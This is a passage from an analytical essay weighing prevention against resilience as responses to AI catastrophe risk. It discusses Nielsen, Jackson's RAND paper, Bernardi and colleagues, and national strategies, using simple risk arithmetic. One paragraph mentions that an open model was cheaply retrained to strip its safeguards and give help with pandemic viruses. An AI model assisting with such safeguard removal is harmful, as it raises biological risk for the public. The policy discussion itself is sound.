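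Narayanan and Kapoor, who think forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, make resilience the centre of their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would rely mainly on later defences, such as email filters. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because that creates single points of failure. They also value resilience because it helps in many possible futures, so people who disagree about the probabilities can still support it. However, they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and institutions would have much less time to adjust if it took only a few years.

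### Nielsen's argument against relying on alignment

The physicist Michael Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion from far more pessimistic assumptions. His concern in *ASI existential risk* (2025) is that superintelligence will make it much easier to discover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most or all of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies can be discovered. If it is true, even an AI system that obeys its user perfectly is dangerous, because some users will want the recipe.

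Nielsen thinks alignment doesn't solve this problem, because other people can build or modify systems without the safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic viruses. Alignment leaves the world just as vulnerable to such a virus, and Nielsen thinks it may bring the danger closer. Training models on human feedback began as alignment research, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success, which helped start a race to build stronger systems.

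Nielsen argues convincingly that alignment doesn't make the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies in human hands. His further claim, that much alignment work increases the total risk, holds only if that work speeds up AI a lot. Suppose misaligned AI and human misuse each carry a 5% risk. If alignment work halves the first but raises the second by a fifth because AI arrives sooner, the total still falls from 10% to 8.5%. The total rises only if the work increases the risk of misuse by more than half, and Nielsen doesn't estimate the effect.

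He suggests that people who work on safety should ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. He nearly always prefers the second, though he admits he can't see a complete path to success. He also warns that institutions may not keep pace with superintelligence and that some simple weapons are very hard to defend against. Both warnings are also reasons against relying on resilience.

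### Accidents that nobody foresees

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper from July, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience on grounds that don't depend on superintelligence. The argument builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of normal accidents, which holds that in a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures combine in ways no designer foresees, so some accidents will happen despite every safety device. Jackson expects such accidents when companies connect AI agents to power grids, supply chains and one another's computers.

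Most resilience measures work even if no one knows what caused an incident. A hospital with its own generator can keep the lights on whether the blackout came from a terrorist, a foreign army or an AI agent's mistake. Jackson considers this a large advantage over policies that depend on identifying the culprit first, because that may take a long time.

Separating triggers from preconditions matters more if forecasters have missed some triggers. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with six percentage points from triggers on a government's list and four from triggers nobody has thought of. Halving the risk from the listed triggers lowers the total to 7%. General preparations achieve the same if they reduce vulnerability to every trigger by only 30%. Many defences aren't that general, though. Air filters don't protect against a blackout, and checks on DNA orders don't stop a cyberattack.

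*A critique of The Precipice* goes further and proposes building resilience to an acceptable level before working on particular risks, on the grounds that nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented event. It compares relying on such calculations to banking before 2008, when banks trusted their calculations and took on rare but enormous risks. The post admits that its approach is harsh, because it protects humanity's survival while accepting that many people may die.

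Jackson also thinks resilience can make a country more competitive. The first country to develop very advanced AI gets its benefits early, but a rival that suffers less from accidents may do better in the long run. In Jackson's illustration the rival's accident costs are 5% lower. Whether that is enough depends on how large the costs are. If AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 95, the leader gains 5 a year and the rival 9.75. A rival that starts two years late overtakes the leader about four years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only 50, overtaking takes 42 years. (Both figures assume that AI accidents cost the rival nothing before it starts.)

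Jackson sets aside the most extreme outcomes, so the paper is better evidence about frequent, moderate accidents than about extinction. It is still relevant to catastrophe because regular small failures give operators practice, and some catastrophes may begin as small failures that spread. Jackson adds that the case for resilience is not an argument against prevention.

### The case for putting prevention first

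Dangers often arrive before society has built defences against them. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to put measures against smoking in place after its harms were widely understood. They worry that AI could create problems faster than institutions can solve them. A country that ignores the early stages of mass job losses, for example, may find the resulting unrest much harder to deal with. They also worry that some of the damage could be irreversible. In those cases, people would not get a second chance to apply what they had learned.

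Prevention also requires fewer people to act. Jackson's programme for resilience has tasks for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators, local emergency services and national governments. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A company may also hesitate to pay for protection if a careless supplier could still bring it down. Researchers noticed this problem in American infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A regulator testing the most advanced models, by contrast, deals with only a handful of developers. Even Bernardi and colleagues think controls may stay workable if they apply to the most advanced systems at the time, instead of to everything above a fixed level.

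Better protection may encourage people to take more risks. Bernardi and colleagues count it as a benefit of adaptation that developers could release more models openly. Jackson recommends resilience measures partly because "they support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability". Both may be right that society would gain from this, but the extra risks would offset some of the protection. If a country halves its vulnerability and then takes risks that make triggers 50% more frequent, the danger falls by a quarter instead of a half, and if triggers double, it doesn't fall at all.

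The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Controls on developers work best now, while few companies can build the strongest systems. Defences take time to build, so they work best later. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year. Controls would halve the risk for five years, after which too many developers could evade them. Defences would take five years to build and would halve the risk from then on.

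| What a government does | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% |
| Controls on developers only | 7.3% |
| Defences only | 7.3% |
| Controls now, defences started in year six | 7.3% |
| Controls and defences both started now | 4.9% |

Defences are slow to build, so a government that starts on them only after controls fail will get no benefit from them within the decade. This delay is an equally good reason to use controls immediately and to start on defences at the same time. The case for starting defences now fails only if they would hardly work even when finished, as people who expect a hostile superintelligence believe.

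### What governments and companies have committed

National strategies mention both kinds of work but mostly promote AI. According to Jackson, the American AI Action Plan of 2025 aims to win a race through fast development and deployment, and would have the government lead in testing advanced models for national security risks. China's 2025 AI+ policy calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The European Union's AI Act focuses heavily on safety and risk management. Of these measures, China's emergency response is the most clearly aimed at what happens after a trigger. Jackson complains that national strategies don't treat the ability to cope with AI accidents as a source of advantage.

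Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. The American rules of November 2026 on buying synthetic DNA will address a precondition, though only for part of the market. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to two areas, health and technical work on AI resilience. "Resilience" can mean safer AI models as well as sturdier hospitals, so the announcement doesn't show how much will go towards lowering vulnerability. For comparison, Jackson reports that American investment in developing advanced AI has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

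Nielsen has a plausible explanation for why AI companies favour prevention inside their own products. A well-behaved model sells better, so alignment partly pays for itself. Nobody earns much by making a whole country harder to harm, which leaves that work to governments and donors. If he is right, it makes sense to look for cheap ways to reduce a country's vulnerability. So few people have tried that the first halving may still be cheap, though his explanation doesn't prove it.

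### Giving defenders a head start

One policy combines the two approaches. Developers can release a strong model in stages and let defenders use it first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend both, citing the example of an advanced model that finds and fixes software flaws before weaker, widely available models can exploit them.

How much a head start helps depends on what the defenders do with it. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 flaws in an electricity company's software, and the company can fix 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model three months later, 700 flaws will still be open, but if they get it after ten months, none will be. Hiring enough engineers to fix 300 a month would leave 100 open after three months, so a government could gain as much from paying for repairs as from a longer delay. A head start also helps less where the defence is physical. An AI system might design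 a better air filter in an afternoon, but people would need much longer to install it in every school.

During the break-in at Hugging Face, commercial models' filters blocked the defenders' requests for help. This supports giving defenders access in advance, and a list of approved defenders might have avoided the problem. The list would also create a new target, since an attacker who stole an approved defender's password would have the same access.

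### Whether forecasts play any part

Probability estimates have little visible influence on any of this. Bernardi and colleagues don't say how likely their example threats are. Jackson assigns no probabilities to the four scenarios, which range from a large net benefit from AI to a large net harm, and describes the national strategies without mentioning a forecast behind any of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite estimates between 0.00003% and 5% for various routes to irreversible collapse, but they derive their advice from the structure of the formula without using the numbers.

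This is understandable, since being told that the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 10% does little to help an official decide how to spend $1 billion. The cyberattack question proposed earlier for expert panels would be more useful if panelists had to estimate how far that sum would lower v if spent on manual controls, and r if spent on testing AI models. Engineers could check part of the estimate for v within a year or two by equipping one region with manual controls, switching off its automatic controls in a drill, and timing how long crews take to restore power.
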